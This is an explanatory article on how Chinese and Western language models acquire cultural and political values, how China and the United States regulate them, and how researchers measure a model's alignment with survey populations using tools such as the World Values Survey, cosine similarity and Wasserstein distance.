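# Cultural alignment and political bias in Chinese and Western language models

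## How language models acquire values and how governments regulate them

A large language model is a program that produces text by repeatedly predicting what is likely to come next. Chatbots such as ChatGPT, DeepSeek and Doubao run on these models, and people ask them about marriage, religion and politics as well as homework and code. An answer about divorce or a protest emphasizes some considerations and omits others, so two models can answer the same question very differently. Researchers study these differences as cultural alignment, which is how closely a model's answers on questions of value match those of a given population, and as political bias. Political bias is a systematic lean in the answers for or against a state, leader, party or policy.

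Much of this research compares models by origin, meaning the developer's home country. Western models are those from companies in North America or Europe. Chinese law requires AI services for the public to uphold "core socialist values", but people in many other countries now use Chinese models too.

### Where values enter a model

Developers build a model in stages, and values can enter at each one. In pretraining, the model learns to predict very large amounts of text, mostly from the web. After each error, the training process slightly adjusts the model's parameters (also called weights), the numbers that determine its output. The model becomes more likely to produce views that appear often in the text, even though nobody gives it a list of values at this stage. It learns little about subjects that rarely appear.

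In post-training, the later stages of training, the developer shapes how the model behaves, including how it answers and refuses requests. The developer typically trains the model on sample answers, has people or other models compare its replies, and adjusts its parameters to make the kinds of replies they prefer more likely. Because the developer writes the instructions for these comparisons, it can decide whether the model takes a side, sets out several views or declines to answer.

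Distillation trains one model, the student, on the outputs of another, the teacher. It is an inexpensive way to transfer skill, but the student can also pick up the teacher's tone, framing and refusals. In February 2026 the American company Anthropic alleged that three Chinese developers, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax, had used large numbers of fraudulent accounts to collect its models' outputs for distillation, as Wang (2026) reports in *PRC State-centric AI Governance Weakens Protection of Rights*. If they did, some of the Chinese models' tone, framing and refusals may come from Western models.

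The operator of a deployed model can add controls without changing the model's parameters. A system prompt gives the model standing instructions before the user's question. A filter is a separate program that screens the question or the reply and blocks what it recognises as prohibited. The same model can therefore behave differently depending on how people access it. CEIAS, a research institute in Bratislava, tested four Chinese models in April 2026. It notes in *Chinese LLMs and the spillover effects of political alignment* (2026) that the same question can get different replies through a chat app, the developer's programming interface and a reseller.

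The question "Who was Liu Xiaobo?" shows how each layer could change an answer. Liu was a Chinese dissident who called for an end to one-party rule, went to prison and won the Nobel Peace Prize. A model whose pretraining text hardly mentioned him might invent a biography. For *Political censorship in large language models originating from China*, Pan and Xu (2026) asked nine models 145 questions about Chinese politics, and one Chinese model described Liu as a Japanese scientist known for work on nuclear weapons technology. They add that blocking, as well as limited knowledge, can lead to such errors. A model trained on plenty of text about Liu, but whose post-training discouraged the subject, might apologise and explain that it can provide only "objective information", a phrase the researchers found in refusals by ChatGLM, an early Chinese model. A student distilled from that model would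 tend to learn the apology, while a student of a Western teacher would more probably describe the dissident and the prize. A model with a system prompt to keep every answer about China positive might leave out the prison sentence. A filter could end the exchange. On Baidu's Ernie Bot, certain prompts bring up a suggestion to change the topic, and the earlier conversation disappears. A user who sees only the reply usually cannot tell which layer produced it.

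### The main model families

An open-weight model is one whose trained parameters anyone can download, run and modify. Users reach a closed model only through services that its developer controls or licenses. The main families in late 2026 are these:

| Developer | Origin | Family | Weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | China | Qwen | Mostly open |
| DeepSeek | China | DeepSeek | Open |
| Moonshot AI | China | Kimi | Open |
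| Z.ai (formerly Zhipu AI) | China | GLM | Open |
| Baidu | China | Ernie | Partly open |
| ByteDance | China | Doubao | Closed |
| OpenAI | United States | GPT | Closed, apart from gpt-oss |
| Anthropic | United States | Claude | Closed |
| Google | United States | Gemini | Closed, with a smaller open family, Gemma |
| Meta | United States | Llama (its older family) | Open |
| xAI | United States | Grok | Closed, apart from older versions |
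| Mistral | France | Mistral | Mostly open |

Chinese developers tend to release their models openly. Meinhardt, Nong and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond DeepSeek*, count more than a dozen Chinese organisations that publish powerful models, and describe a shift to licences that permit broad use, modification and redistribution. Even Baidu, whose chief executive had long praised closed models, released the weights of Ernie 4.5 in June 2025. The large exception is Doubao, which had over 382 million monthly users in the first half of 2026, according to the Beijing Municipal Government's *Beijing's AI Sector Attracts Over 95 Billion Yuan in Financing* (2026).

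A downloaded model runs without the filters and system prompts of the developer's own service, but it keeps the effects of pretraining and post-training in its parameters. Further training can change those parameters without removing an earlier slant. Wang cites a report by the China Media Project, a research group, on a Ugandan chatbot that local developers built by retraining Qwen 3. The chatbot repeated Beijing's preferred accounts of China and softened criticism of Uganda's own government.

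United States purchasing rules now define an open-weight model as one whose parameters are public but whose training code and data remain private, according to the law firm Wiley Rein's *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause* (2026). Outsiders mostly have to infer from a model's behaviour what text it was trained on.

### China's Interim Measures

China's main regulation for language models is the *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services*. The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the internet regulator, issued it with six other agencies in July 2023, and it took effect on 15 August. It followed rules on recommendation algorithms, in force since March 2022, and on synthetic media, in force since January 2023. In *中国人工智能监管法规全景解析*, the lawyers 解, 任 and 周 (2026) trace the series onwards to the 2026 measures on services that imitate human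 interaction. AGORA (2023), an archive of AI laws, has an English translation of the Interim Measures under the same title.

Article 2 limits the Measures to services offered to the public in mainland China. They do not cover a company or university that develops a model without offering it to that public, and they appear not to cover a service that a Chinese company runs only for customers abroad. However, a developer that wants to sell in China still has reason to train its model with Chinese rules in mind, and it may then use the same weights abroad.

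Article 4 sets out the main political requirements. Providers and users must uphold the core socialist values, the Communist Party's official list of twelve, which runs from prosperity and democracy to patriotism and friendship. The Measures do not define the term. Article 4 also bans content that incites people to subvert the state or overturn the socialist system, endangers national security, harms the nation's image, promotes separatism or undermines social stability. The ban extends to terrorism, ethnic hatred, violence, obscenity and false information. The article also calls for measures against discrimination and for accurate, reliable output. These requirements can conflict, since a correct account of a massacre may well harm the nation's image, and Article 4 gives no rule for deciding which one prevails.

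Article 7 governs training data. Providers must use data and base models from lawful sources, respect intellectual property, and have consent or another legal ground for using personal information. They must also work to improve the "truth, accuracy, objectivity, and diversity" of the data. The article's political effect comes from the word "lawful" and the ban in Article 4, not from any requirement to train on Party newspapers. Wang argues that, in practice, developers must keep material the Party considers sensitive out of training and build filters to catch what remains. Article 8 requires providers to write clear rules for data labelers, train them and spot-check their work, which extends the regulation to part of post-training.

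Article 17 requires services with "public opinion properties or the capacity for social mobilization" to pass a security assessment and file their algorithms with the authorities. Pan and Xu describe this as government approval of every Chinese model before release. The article's wording is narrower than that, but it is broad enough to cover almost any public chatbot.

Technical standards turn these general duties into a test. CEIAS describes TC260-003, a document of February 2024, and GB/T 45654-2025, the national standard that replaced it in November 2025. A provider submits 2,000 test questions covering several kinds of risk, including violations of core socialist values, discrimination and infringement of commercial rights. The model must respond acceptably to at least 90 per cent of them, either by refusing or by answering within approved limits. It may wrongly refuse no more than 5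 per cent of the harmless questions. The provider must also maintain a library of at least 10,000 keywords.

The limit on wrongful refusals gives developers a reason to teach a model approved answers, because a model that refused every political question would risk failing. But CEIAS notes that the companies most likely write the harmless questions themselves, so a model can stay under the 5 per cent limit and still refuse many innocent questions close to a sensitive subject.

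### Filing, audits and penalties

The number of services that have gone through this procedure has grown quickly. By the end of 2025 the total was 748, including 446 filed that year, according to MLex's *China's generative AI registry expands as filings, registrations surge in 2025* (2026). By 31 October 2026 it had risen by 497 to 1,245, according to the regulator's own notice, 国家网信办's *关于发布生成式人工智能服务已备案信息的公告（2026年9月至10月）* (2026). Another 955 applications that only call an already filed model had registered with local offices. The totals count services, so they overstate the number of distinct models.

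Foreign companies that serve mainland users also file. The business outlet 第一财经 reported alongside *国家网信办：9月至10月新增133款生成式人工智能服务在国家网信办完成备案* (2026) that Apple's generative AI service had completed a filing for tablets and laptops by early November 2026. Article 20 of the Measures provides for "technical measures" against foreign services that do not comply, which in practice means blocking them. China began to block ChatGPT in February 2023, before the Measures existed.

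Supervision continues after launch. Under Article 14, a provider that discovers illegal output must stop it, retrain the model to correct the fault and report the matter. Article 19 requires providers to cooperate with inspections and to explain, on request, the sources of their training data, their labelling rules and how their algorithms work. Pan and Xu cite the Carnegie Endowment, an American research institute, which described specialised CAC teams whose audits focused on replies to politically sensitive questions.

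They also describe a CAC campaign against the misuse of AI that ran from April to July 2025. According to the regulator's report, the developer Baichuan stopped using questionable data sources and set strict standards for collecting web pages, while 360 and DeepInsight Technology improved the systems that block politically sensitive and pornographic material. These examples indicate that official pressure affects the pretraining text as well as the filters, although the regulator has an interest in reporting success.

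Article 21 refers most violations to existing statutes on cybersecurity, data and personal information. Where those statutes do not cover a violation, the authorities may warn the provider, criticise it publicly or order corrections. They may suspend the service if the provider refuses to make corrections or the case is serious. Amendments that took effect on 1 January 2026 raised the penalties under the Cybersecurity Law.

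Pan and Xu found that Chinese models refused political questions far more often than Western ones, but they caution that their comparison is observational and cannot establish whether these rules are the cause.

### Western defaults and United States purchasing rules

Western developers largely choose their models' defaults themselves, through post-training, usage policies and system prompts. Some publish their aims, as OpenAI does in its Model Spec and Anthropic does in what it calls a constitution. Since 2025 the United States government has also used its position as a customer to influence developers' choices.

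On 23 July 2025 President Donald Trump signed Executive Order 14319, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government* (2025). It directs federal agencies to buy only language models that satisfy two principles. "Truth-seeking" requires models to answer factual questions truthfully and acknowledge uncertainty where the evidence is incomplete. "Ideological neutrality" requires them to be nonpartisan and not slant replies towards "ideological dogmas such as DEI" (diversity, equity and inclusion). Developers may not deliberately build in partisan judgments unless the user asks for them or can readily see them.

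The order's version of neutrality itself leans in one political direction, since it names a single ideology, places ideas such as unconscious bias and systemic racism under it, and gives no example of a slant towards the political right. An analysis by Brookings, a Washington research institute, describes Trump's view as the inverse of the Biden administration's emphasis on equity and raises the question of what freedom from such dogmas would mean in practice.

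The order imposes no legal requirements on the private market. At the signing, Trump also encouraged all American companies to reject "poisonous Marxism" in their technology, according to Axios' *Trump signs executive order to bar "woke" AI from federal dollars* (2025), but this appeal was not legally binding.

Later documents put the order into effect, in milder language. *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (Vought, 2025), the White House budget director's memorandum of December 2025, repeats the principles without the words "such as DEI". It relies chiefly on disclosure. Agencies must ask a seller for its acceptable use policy, a summary document about the model or its data, guidance for users and a channel for complaints. They may also ask about system prompts, filters, tests for bias, training outside the United States and changes made to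 satisfy another government's rules. That last item would cover changes made to a model for a Chinese filing. The memorandum lapses after two years unless the budget office extends it.

The General Services Administration (GSA), a central purchasing agency, put its own contract clause into effect on 19 October 2026. *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts* (Will, 2026) reports that the final text dropped the ban on embedding partisan judgments and most mentions of "unbiased AI principles". Contractors must instead make "reasonable efforts" to have the model answer factual questions accurately and objectively. The government keeps the right to test models for "unsolicited ideological content" and to suspend their use at any time. The clause is an interim policy, and formal rulemaking has yet to follow.

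The Defense Department took a firmer line the next day, 20 October, in a memorandum that calls compliance with the White House directives mandatory and supplies model contract language (Harper, 2026, *Pentagon issues guidance on AI procurements*).

China and the United States both put pressure on language models, but China's pressure is much stronger. Its rules cover every service with influence on public opinion, usually before launch, and protect the state from criticism. A provider that defies them can lose the whole domestic market. An American developer that ignores the federal principles loses federal contracts but can still sell the same model to everyone else. The American rules do not forbid criticism of the government, but they can affect other customers, because a company that finds it expensive to maintain a separate federal version may change the model for everyone.

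### State-aligned text

People who debate what Chinese models learn often conflate Chinese text, state media and text that merely agrees with the government. State-aligned text agrees with a government's policy, whether the state wrote it, ordered it or only allowed it. Examples include a ministry's white paper and a post that censors had no reason to remove, such as a private blogger's praise of a new railway. State-coordinated media is a narrower class that excludes the blogger's post. It consists of news that a state has scripted or selected, such as an official article that dozens of newspapers print word for word on instruction.

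The language of a text does not determine its political position. A Taiwanese editorial written in Chinese can oppose Beijing's claim to the island, and an English dispatch from Xinhua, China's official news agency, can support it. A recipe in either language usually takes no position.

A government can shape training text by adding or removing material. Pan and Xu note that Chinese government positions appear in widely used training data and affect what models produce. They also point out that decades of censorship have left little information about protests and other collective action in Chinese digital text. Deletion raises the share of state-aligned text in what remains, even if officials write nothing new.

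The definition of state-aligned text applies to any government. An American columnist who defends Washington's tariffs produces state-aligned text, but training data drawn from the American press will also include the columnist's opponents. Data produced under heavy censorship contains far fewer opposing views. State-coordinated media is easier to count than state-aligned text as a whole, because researchers can match documents against known official articles, whereas deciding whether a blog post agrees with policy takes judgment. A count of coordinated articles therefore gives a minimum for the amount of state-aligned text in a collection, and the true amount may be much larger.

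## The claim that state-aligned models suit other regions better

Many observers expected censorship to hold Chinese models back. In 2023 Xu Chenggang, a China scholar at Stanford University, predicted that it would keep them from approaching "the level of ChatGPT", according to ChinaFile's *Censorship Is Not Deterring Global Adoption of Chinese AI*. An opposite claim is that state-aligned text makes Chinese models a better fit for much of the world, because people in Asia, Africa and Latin America share more of the values in that text than of the values in Western models. As an argument it has four premises:

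1. State-aligned text changes the values a model expresses.
2. Chinese models therefore express values that differ from those of Western models.
3. People in other regions are closer to those values than to the values of Western models.
4. People trust, choose or are persuaded by models that share their values.

Yaqiu Wang, a fellow at the University of Chicago, told ChinaFile that censorship shapes a model's "underlying training distribution", the mix of text from which it learns, so false information can leak into subjects with no political content. But an article that defends Beijing's position on Taiwan may contain nothing about divorce or the care of elderly parents. For the argument to hold, state-aligned text must also carry a moral outlook, such as greater respect for authority, and post-training must leave that outlook in place.

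Even then, Chinese and Western models might not differ much, because the Chinese government positions that Pan and Xu noted in widely used training data could shift both groups. If the models did differ, the cause could be something other than the training text, such as the instructions developers write for post-training.

"Other regions" covers many populations. A devout Muslim in Indonesia may agree with Chinese state media about respect for authority but disagree about religion, since the Communist Party is officially atheist. The model closer to a population's views can also still be far from them. Suppose a survey asks how justifiable divorce is on a scale from 1 to 10, and the average answer in one country is 3. If a Chinese model answers 6 and a Western model answers 8, the Chinese model is two points closer to the average but still three points away from it.

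### Four senses of resonance

The last premise connects shared values with several different reactions. When people say that a model resonates with a population, they could mean any of four reactions, and a model can produce any one of them without the other three.

Cultural alignment means similarity of values, and a model can have it without gaining users' trust or changing their opinions. For example, a university in Nairobi could build a small model whose answers about marriage, religion and elders closely match a survey of Kenyans. If it made so many arithmetic mistakes that the few students who tested it stopped believing anything it said, they would go back to their usual chatbot with their opinions unchanged.

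Trust means that people expect the model's answers to be accurate and honest. A pharmacist in Lima has read that an American model makes very few errors about drug interactions, and she would accept its advice on a dose without checking. But she never uses it, because her employer bought a different program, and its answers about family life are far from her own views as a committed Catholic.

Persuasion means that using the model moves people's opinions towards the position it presents. For example, a student in Jakarta might have to debate a chatbot about a planned dam for a class. He considers it biased, dislikes its indifference to religion and never uses it again, but its argument about flood control changes his mind. Critics of Chinese models often worry about this kind of influence. Siyi Zhou, a researcher at the University of Southern California, told ChinaFile that users risk having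 their beliefs shaped by Beijing's propaganda.

Adoption means that people or organisations use a model, which they can do without asking it about values or changing their opinions. For example, a courier company in Accra uses a Chinese open-weight model to tell customers where their parcels are, because it costs less than the alternatives. The customers do not know which model they are using.

Each sense of "suit" needs its own evidence. Download counts measure adoption but provide almost no information about values. A close match on a survey does not show that anyone trusts the model.

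### Official and commercial statements of the claim

Chinese officials come closest to the claim when they talk about culture. President Xi Jinping said in his speech opening the World AI Conference in Shanghai in July 2026 that AI should not "erode or undermine the diversity of world civilizations" (Xi, 2026). He promised developing countries 5,000 training places over five years, and joint AI centres with the African Union, the Southeast Asian bloc ASEAN and four other groups. A day earlier, 29 countries, including Indonesia, Pakistan and Kazakhstan, had agreed to found a World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization, the Shanghai news site Sixth Tone reported.

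Johanna Costigan, an editor at the research project DigiChina, argues in its *Forum* that policymakers in Washington are not the audience for such lines. She thinks China's offers are more persuasive in countries without a leading AI company. She also doubts that Beijing would put cultural diversity before its political preferences. For example, she finds it hard to imagine Beijing supporting the model that Taiwan is developing based on its own government data and minority languages, partly to depend less on Chinese models.

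Xi's speech supports only part of the four-premise argument. He wants "humanity's common values" to shape AI, which implies one set of values for everyone and no special match between China and its partners. Other official statements rest mainly on cost and access. The foreign ministry presents open-source models as a way to lower costs for developing countries, according to People's Daily's *China will use AI conference to push inclusive, beneficial AI* (2026). Its spokesperson Mao Ning said in September that China wanted to help countries of the Global South (loosely, the developing world) develop AI in a way that suits their needs, according to Global Times' *China to work with all parties to ensure AI delivers sustainable value* (2026). An opinion article on a Chinese state website, *Why China's AI vision is winning the Global South* (2026), also bases its argument on how countries govern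 the technology and "who is allowed to access it".

Some Chinese scholars and executives speak more directly about influence. *Guided Intelligence*, a China Media Project report by Colville, Yang and colleagues, cites a journalism professor at Fudan University in Shanghai who wrote for a journal under the Party's Propaganda Department in December 2024. The professor wanted generative AI to provide "an alternative narrative that is different from 'Western-centrism'", with answers tailored to different foreign audiences. Liu Qingfeng, chairman of the Chinese company iFlytek, said in October 2025 that the company must offer the world "a second option" to ChatGPT. The professor's plan differs from the four-premise argument because a model that tailors its answers would fit each audience whatever values its training text contains.

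Outside China, the complaint about Western models is often more explicit. In August 2025 Malaysia's deputy prime minister, Ahmad Zahid Hamidi, launched NurAI, a chatbot for Muslims built on a DeepSeek model. He said that most global AI systems come from the West and that their values are "not necessarily in line with our way of life" (Bernama, *Malaysia Launches NurAI, World's First Shariah-Compliant LLM Application*, 2025). He also complained of answers that contradicted Islamic financial law and relied on unsound sources about matters of faith.

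Zetrix AI, the maker of NurAI, extends the complaint to Chinese models. According to the news site TechNode Global, it says existing Western and Chinese models "often lack alignment with Islamic values" and with the development priorities of the Global South. Fadzli Shah, a co-founder, makes the same point in Islamonweb's *Malaysia Launches First Shariah-Aligned AI Language Model*. The company has a product to sell, but it chose to build NurAI on DeepSeek, so it evidently considers the technology useful even though it must add the values itself.

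Singapore's digital minister, Josephine Teo, made a narrower criticism in *Transcript of Minister Josephine Teo's Fireside Chat at Fortune Brainstorm AI* (2025). She said that models trained mainly on English and Western text "will have difficulties being applied in the Southeast Asian context", where people speak more than a thousand local languages. Singapore therefore developed its own model, SEA-LION, and trained it on languages such as Malay, Tamil and Indonesian. Her argument in the chat was mostly about missing data and answer quality. In *Remarks by Minister Josephine Teo at the Panel Discussion* she went further and said that regions could work together on models' difficulty in "reflecting our cultures and values".

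Teo welcomed DeepSeek because it brought costs down, but she did not offer Chinese models as the solution. She saw "room for both" large foreign models and regional ones, and said many companies would combine them. Nature Asia describes researchers from Cape Town to Riyadh who are also building their own systems, with local languages and regional knowledge, instead of depending on the United States and China.

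Together these statements make a reasonable case against relying on Western models alone. English text and American companies have shaped the best-known chatbots. Even *Made-in China, Thinking in America* (Haslett, Huang and colleagues, 2025), which rejects the idea that Chinese models have Chinese values, observes that American technocrats decide what counts as harm and help for hundreds of millions of users. A supporter of the claim could add that Chinese models come from a society that also gives great weight to family and community, and that their open weights let local developers change whatever does not fit. But the complaints from Malaysia and Singapore show only that Western models may fit badly, and neither government argues that Chinese values fit better.

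### Rival accounts

Some researchers think the developer's country determines a model's values. *Large Language Models Reflect the Ideology of their Creators* (Buyl, Rogiers and colleagues, 2024) argues that a model's ideological stance appears to reflect the worldview of its creators. On this view, a Chinese company could give a model Chinese views even if most of its training text came from America. *We're Cooked!* (2026), a study that has models translate recipes with references to political conflicts, cites Bladon and Bent (2026) for the view that much geopolitical bias comes from post-training. The White House also seems to assume that models have a national outlook. Its July 2025 AI plan called for open models "founded on American values", according to ChinaFile.

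Haslett and colleagues hold that Chinese and American models alike express American values. *DeepSeek's WEIRD Behavior* (2025) supports this view, arguing that the American lean does not depend only on where a company builds its model. (WEIRD is psychologists' shorthand for Western, educated, industrialised, rich and democratic societies.) One possible reason is shared training text. The technology investor James Wang told ChinaFile that "the data everyone uses is largely the same." Distillation, in which a model is trained on the outputs of another, would have the same effect if the outputs came from Western models. If this account is correct, Chinese models are no closer than American ones to the values of people in other regions.

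A third possibility is that the language of the prompt determines which views a model expresses. According to *We're Cooked!*, Walker and Timoneda (2025) argue that GPT models answer more conservatively in the languages of conservative societies, because of both the training data and the filters. If so, a question in Swahili would bring out views that are common in Swahili text, whichever company built the model. Haslett and colleagues are sceptical. Models tend to perform worse in languages with little training text, so a different answer in Swahili may reflect weaker reasoning more than the beliefs of Swahili speakers.

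The account matters for users because they can change the prompt language themselves. *The American Ghost in the Machine* (2025) lists three ways to bring a model closer to a culture: switching the prompt language, adding a persona prompt, and pretraining the model for that culture, which is expensive. If switching languages or adding a persona prompt works well enough, users have little reason to choose a model based on where it comes from.

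Price and access could explain the adoption of Chinese models even if values play no part. Christian Guntur Lebang of Lab45, a think tank in Jakarta, told The Wire China, a business magazine, that Indonesian developers consider Claude the better model but "will always pick the cheapest one". Colville and colleagues report that the head of a Nigerian start-up that builds on DeepSeek described Chinese open models as "flexible, low-cost" and helpful for keeping data under local control. Foong Chee Mun, who runs the Malaysian developer YTL AI Labs, worries that the creators of closed systems will always control them. In DigiChina's forum, Kendra Schaefer of the consultancy Trivium China describes Xi's strategy as a bet on countries that cannot afford the leading American models and are wary of institutions they did not help to build.

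The explanation that people chose Qwen because it was free and open is compatible with all the others, since a cheap model can have any values. But it leads to a different prediction about what users will do when access changes. The Wire China reports that Alibaba has closed its latest Qwen models and offers them only by subscription. If this explanation is right, many users should now move to another open model, whereas more of them should be willing to pay if they chose Qwen because it shared their values.

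The accounts also predict different results when someone asks a Chinese model the same question about values in English, Chinese and Swahili. Swahili, which is widely spoken in Kenya and Tanzania, is useful here because models are trained on far less text in it than in English or Chinese.

| Account | Asked in English | Asked in Chinese | Asked in Swahili |
|---|---|---|---|
| State-aligned text (the claim) | Leans towards state-aligned values | Leans the same way, probably more strongly | Closer to East African values than a Western model's answer |
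| Developer's country | Chinese developer's outlook | Chinese developer's outlook | Chinese developer's outlook |
| Shared American values | American values | American values | American values |
| Prompt language | Values common in English text | Values common in Chinese text | Values common in Swahili text, if the model has learned enough of it |
| Price and access | No prediction about values; people use the model if it is cheap and capable | The same | The same, provided its Swahili is good enough |

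Testing a Chinese model only in Chinese would reveal little about why its answers lean Chinese, because state-aligned text, the developer's country and the prompt language would each explain the result equally well. If its answers also leaned Chinese in English, the prompt language would be a less likely explanation. If they leaned American in English, the cause could be either the prompt language or American values shared by all models, and asking in Swahili could help to separate the two. Researchers also need to put the same questions to a Western model. If both models' answers shift in the same direction when the language changes, the language probably matters more than the model's origin.

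More than one account can be right. Buyl and colleagues treat language and origin as separate influences that can reinforce each other. Whose views a model reflects may also depend on the subject. For example, a Chinese model could answer much as an American would on divorce but much as a Chinese official would on Taiwan.

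## How a model's values are compared with a population's

To find out whether a Chinese or a Western model's values are closer to those of people in Kenya, researchers usually start with a questionnaire that social scientists have already given to thousands of people. They put the same questions to each model and calculate how far its answers are from those of each population surveyed.

### The questionnaires

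Researchers usually compare models with people using the World Values Survey (WVS), whose interviewers have asked about religion, family, politics and ethics in repeated rounds since 1981. Together with a sister survey in Europe, the latest complete round covered more than 156,000 people in 92 countries and regions, mostly between 2017 and 2022, according to the European Values Study's *new dataset versions*. The next round began in January 2024 and should finish in 2026, according to the University of Michigan's *WVS World Values Survey*. Researchers therefore still compare new models with opinions from several years ago. In one part of the questionnaire, people rate 19 actions, including divorce, euthanasia and terrorism, from 1 ("never justifiable") to 10 ("always justifiable").

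Ronald Inglehart and Christian Welzel, the founder and vice-president of the association behind the World Values Survey, developed a map that places countries on two axes. One axis runs from traditional to secular-rational values and reflects how much religious doctrine matters in a society, according to the survey's *WVS Cultural Map* (2023). *Exploring the Unknown* (2011) adds that traditional societies emphasise national pride, deference to authority and ties between parents and children, and reject divorce and abortion. The other axis runs from survival to self-expression values. People at the survival end put economic and physical security first, while those at the self-expression end give more weight to personal autonomy and tolerance.

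The map uses ten measures from the survey: happiness, trust in other people, respect for authority, signing petitions, the importance of God, homosexuality, abortion, national pride, and indexes of political priorities and personal autonomy. Principal component analysis, a statistical method, finds the weighted combinations of these answers that vary most between countries. The map's two axes account for more than 70 per cent of the variation between countries. The map leaves out the rest, so a model can have the same position as a country even if its answers to several questions differ from those of the country's people.

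In *Cultural Bias and Cultural Alignment of Large Language Models*, Tao, Viberg and colleagues (2023) placed five GPT models on this map. They told each model to answer as "an average human being", and varied that phrase in ten ways for all but the oldest model. One question was whether greater respect for authority in the future would be good, bad or neither. They measured alignment by the straight-line distance between a model and a country on the map. GPT-4o was 0.20 units from Finland and 4.10 from Jordan.

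The Moral Foundations Questionnaire 2.0 (MFQ-2) measures moral concerns rather than views on particular issues. Atari, Haidt and colleagues developed it with data from 25 populations and presented it in *Morality Beyond the WEIRD* (2023) as a replacement for an earlier version whose scores often could not be validly compared between countries. It has 36 statements, six each for care, equality, proportionality (reward according to contribution), loyalty, authority and purity. One of the authority statements is "I think obedience to parents is an important virtue". Respondents rate each statement from 1 ("does not describe me at all") to 5 ("describes me extremely well"), and researchers average the six ratings for each concern.

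The psychologist Shalom Schwartz's theory distinguishes ten basic values, such as security, power and self-direction. A questionnaire measures these values by asking respondents how similar they are to people described in short portraits. *AI Psychometrics* tested language models on a 57-item version, which includes the item "Thinking up new ideas and being creative is important to her". Answers run from 1 ("not like me at all") to 6 ("very much like me"). The sixth round of the WVS included ten items of this kind, as *Machine Learning Culture* shows, so researchers can also compare models with national samples on Schwartz's values.

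Geert Hofstede, a Dutch social psychologist, compared national cultures on dimensions such as individualism and power distance (the acceptance of unequal power). In Geert Hofstede BV's *Values Survey Module 2013 Questionnaire* (2013), people imagine an ideal job and rate how important it would be to "have a boss (direct superior) you can respect", from 1 (utmost importance) to 5 (very little or none). UBC Sauder's *Values Survey Module (VSM)* assigns this item to power distance.

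Hofstede's questionnaire suits language models poorly. The rules in Geert Hofstede BV's *Values Survey Module* allow comparisons only between groups matched in everything except culture, and state that one person's scores do not reveal that person's culture. A language model is not a sample of people from any society. The questionnaire also includes questions about the respondent's health and about subordinates who fear their boss, but a model has no health and no experience of such subordinates.

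### From ratings to a similarity score

A language model chooses its words partly at random, so its answers to the same question can vary. A setting called temperature controls this randomness, and at 0 the model nearly always gives its most probable answer. Researchers account for the variation by asking each question many times and averaging the ratings. Haslett and colleagues, for example, gave each model the questions 20 times in every condition and told it to reply only with a number.

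The next step removes differences in how respondents use the scale. Some people give high ratings to everything, and so do some models. Researchers subtract each respondent's own average from every rating, which leaves a pattern of acts that the respondent rates above or below their usual level. They can then treat each pattern as an arrow in a space with one dimension per question. Cosine similarity is the cosine of the angle between two arrows:

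similarity = Σ(mᵢ × cᵢ) ÷ (√Σmᵢ² × √Σcᵢ²)

Here mᵢ is the model's centred rating of act i, cᵢ is the country's, and Σ means the sum over all acts. The result is 1 for identical patterns, 0 for unrelated ones and −1 for opposite ones.

Suppose that a model and people in two countries rate four acts from 1 to 10. Each set of ratings averages 5, and the table gives the centred ratings in brackets.

| | Act 1 | Act 2 | Act 3 | Act 4 |
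|---|---|---|---|---|
| Country A | 9 (+4) | 7 (+2) | 3 (−2) | 1 (−4) |
| Country B | 3 (−2) | 6 (+1) | 8 (+3) | 3 (−2) |
| Model | 8 (+3) | 8 (+3) | 3 (−2) | 1 (−4) |

For country A, multiplying the centred ratings gives 12, 6, 4 and 16, a total of 38. Dividing by √38 × √40 gives a similarity of about 0.97. For country B, the products are −6, 3, −6 and 8, a total of −1. Dividing by √38 × √18 gives about −0.04. The model's ratings therefore follow almost the same pattern as country A's and have almost no relation to country B's. Without centring, country B would have scored 0.78, because ratings from 1 to 10 are all positive, which makes any two lists of them look fairly similar.

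However, centring also hides how strict a model is. A second model that rated the acts 5, 4, 2 and 1 would have a similarity of exactly 1 to country A, even though it is four points stricter about the first act. Cosine similarity can show which acts a model condemns more than others, but only the original ratings show how strictly it judges divorce.

### Averages and distributions

A country's average answer may differ from the answer of everyone who lives there. If half of a population gives an act a rating of 1 and the other half gives it a 10, the mean is 5.5. A comparison of averages would then show a perfect match with a model that always answers 5.5.

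The Wasserstein distance compares all the answers instead. It is the smallest average distance the answers must move along the scale to turn one distribution into the other. In this example, the answers at 1 must move up 4.5 points and those at 10 must move down 4.5, so the distance is 4.5 out of a possible 9. Czolgowski and Iyasele (2026) explain in *Cultural Misalignment in Large Language Models* that this measure suits ordered answers because a shift from "strongly agree" to "agree" counts for less than a shift to "strongly disagree". Some other common measures treat the two shifts as equal.

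Liu, Kaneko and Chu (2025), in *On the Alignment of Large Language Models with Global Human Opinion*, convert the distance into a score from 0 to 1 and average it over 144 WVS questions:

alignment = average of [1 − W ÷ (N − 1)]

W is the Wasserstein distance for a question and N is its number of answer options. The divided population and the constant model would score 0.5. Real scores fall in a narrower range. DeepSeek-R1's ran from about 0.79 for the countries it matched worst to 0.90 for those it matched best. On a ten-point question, that gap means the model's answers must move an extra point on average to match the worst-matched countries.

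The measure also penalises consistency. A model that always gives the same answer is 4.5 points from the divided population, whether that answer is 1, 5.5 or 10, and so is every individual in that population. A distribution is a sensible target for a program that simulates an opinion poll, but less clearly so for a chatbot that gives one person advice.

The comparison also depends on how researchers obtain a model's distribution. Liu and colleagues ask the model to give a percentage for each option. Czolgowski and Iyasele cite work by Meister, Guestrin and Hashimoto, who found that such percentages came closer to human distributions than repeated answers did. However, models that could describe a group's opinions often failed to reproduce them when answering one question at a time. The percentages may therefore reflect a model's knowledge of public opinion more than the views it would express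 in conversation.

### Wording, order and format

Nguyen and Ahmad (2026), in *Measurement Validity in LLM Cultural Alignment*, tested how much a model's place on the WVS map depends on incidental details. They put the ten map questions to 12 models, most of them small, with 30 versions of the opening instruction. These combined ten descriptions of the respondent with a neutral, friendly or combative tone. They also repeated one version ten times to measure random variation. For each model and question they calculated a ratio:

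noise-to-signal ratio = (spread across repeats + spread across instructions) ÷ spread between models

A ratio above 1 means the noise exceeds the typical difference between models. This happened in 49 of 117 usable cases, or 42 per cent, and the highest ratio was 5.56. GPT-4o, one of the larger models, failed on six of the ten questions. A change of tone alone moved Mistral-7B by 2.4 map units, more than half the distance Tao and colleagues measured between GPT-4o and Jordan. Qwen2.5-3B moved by only 0.11.

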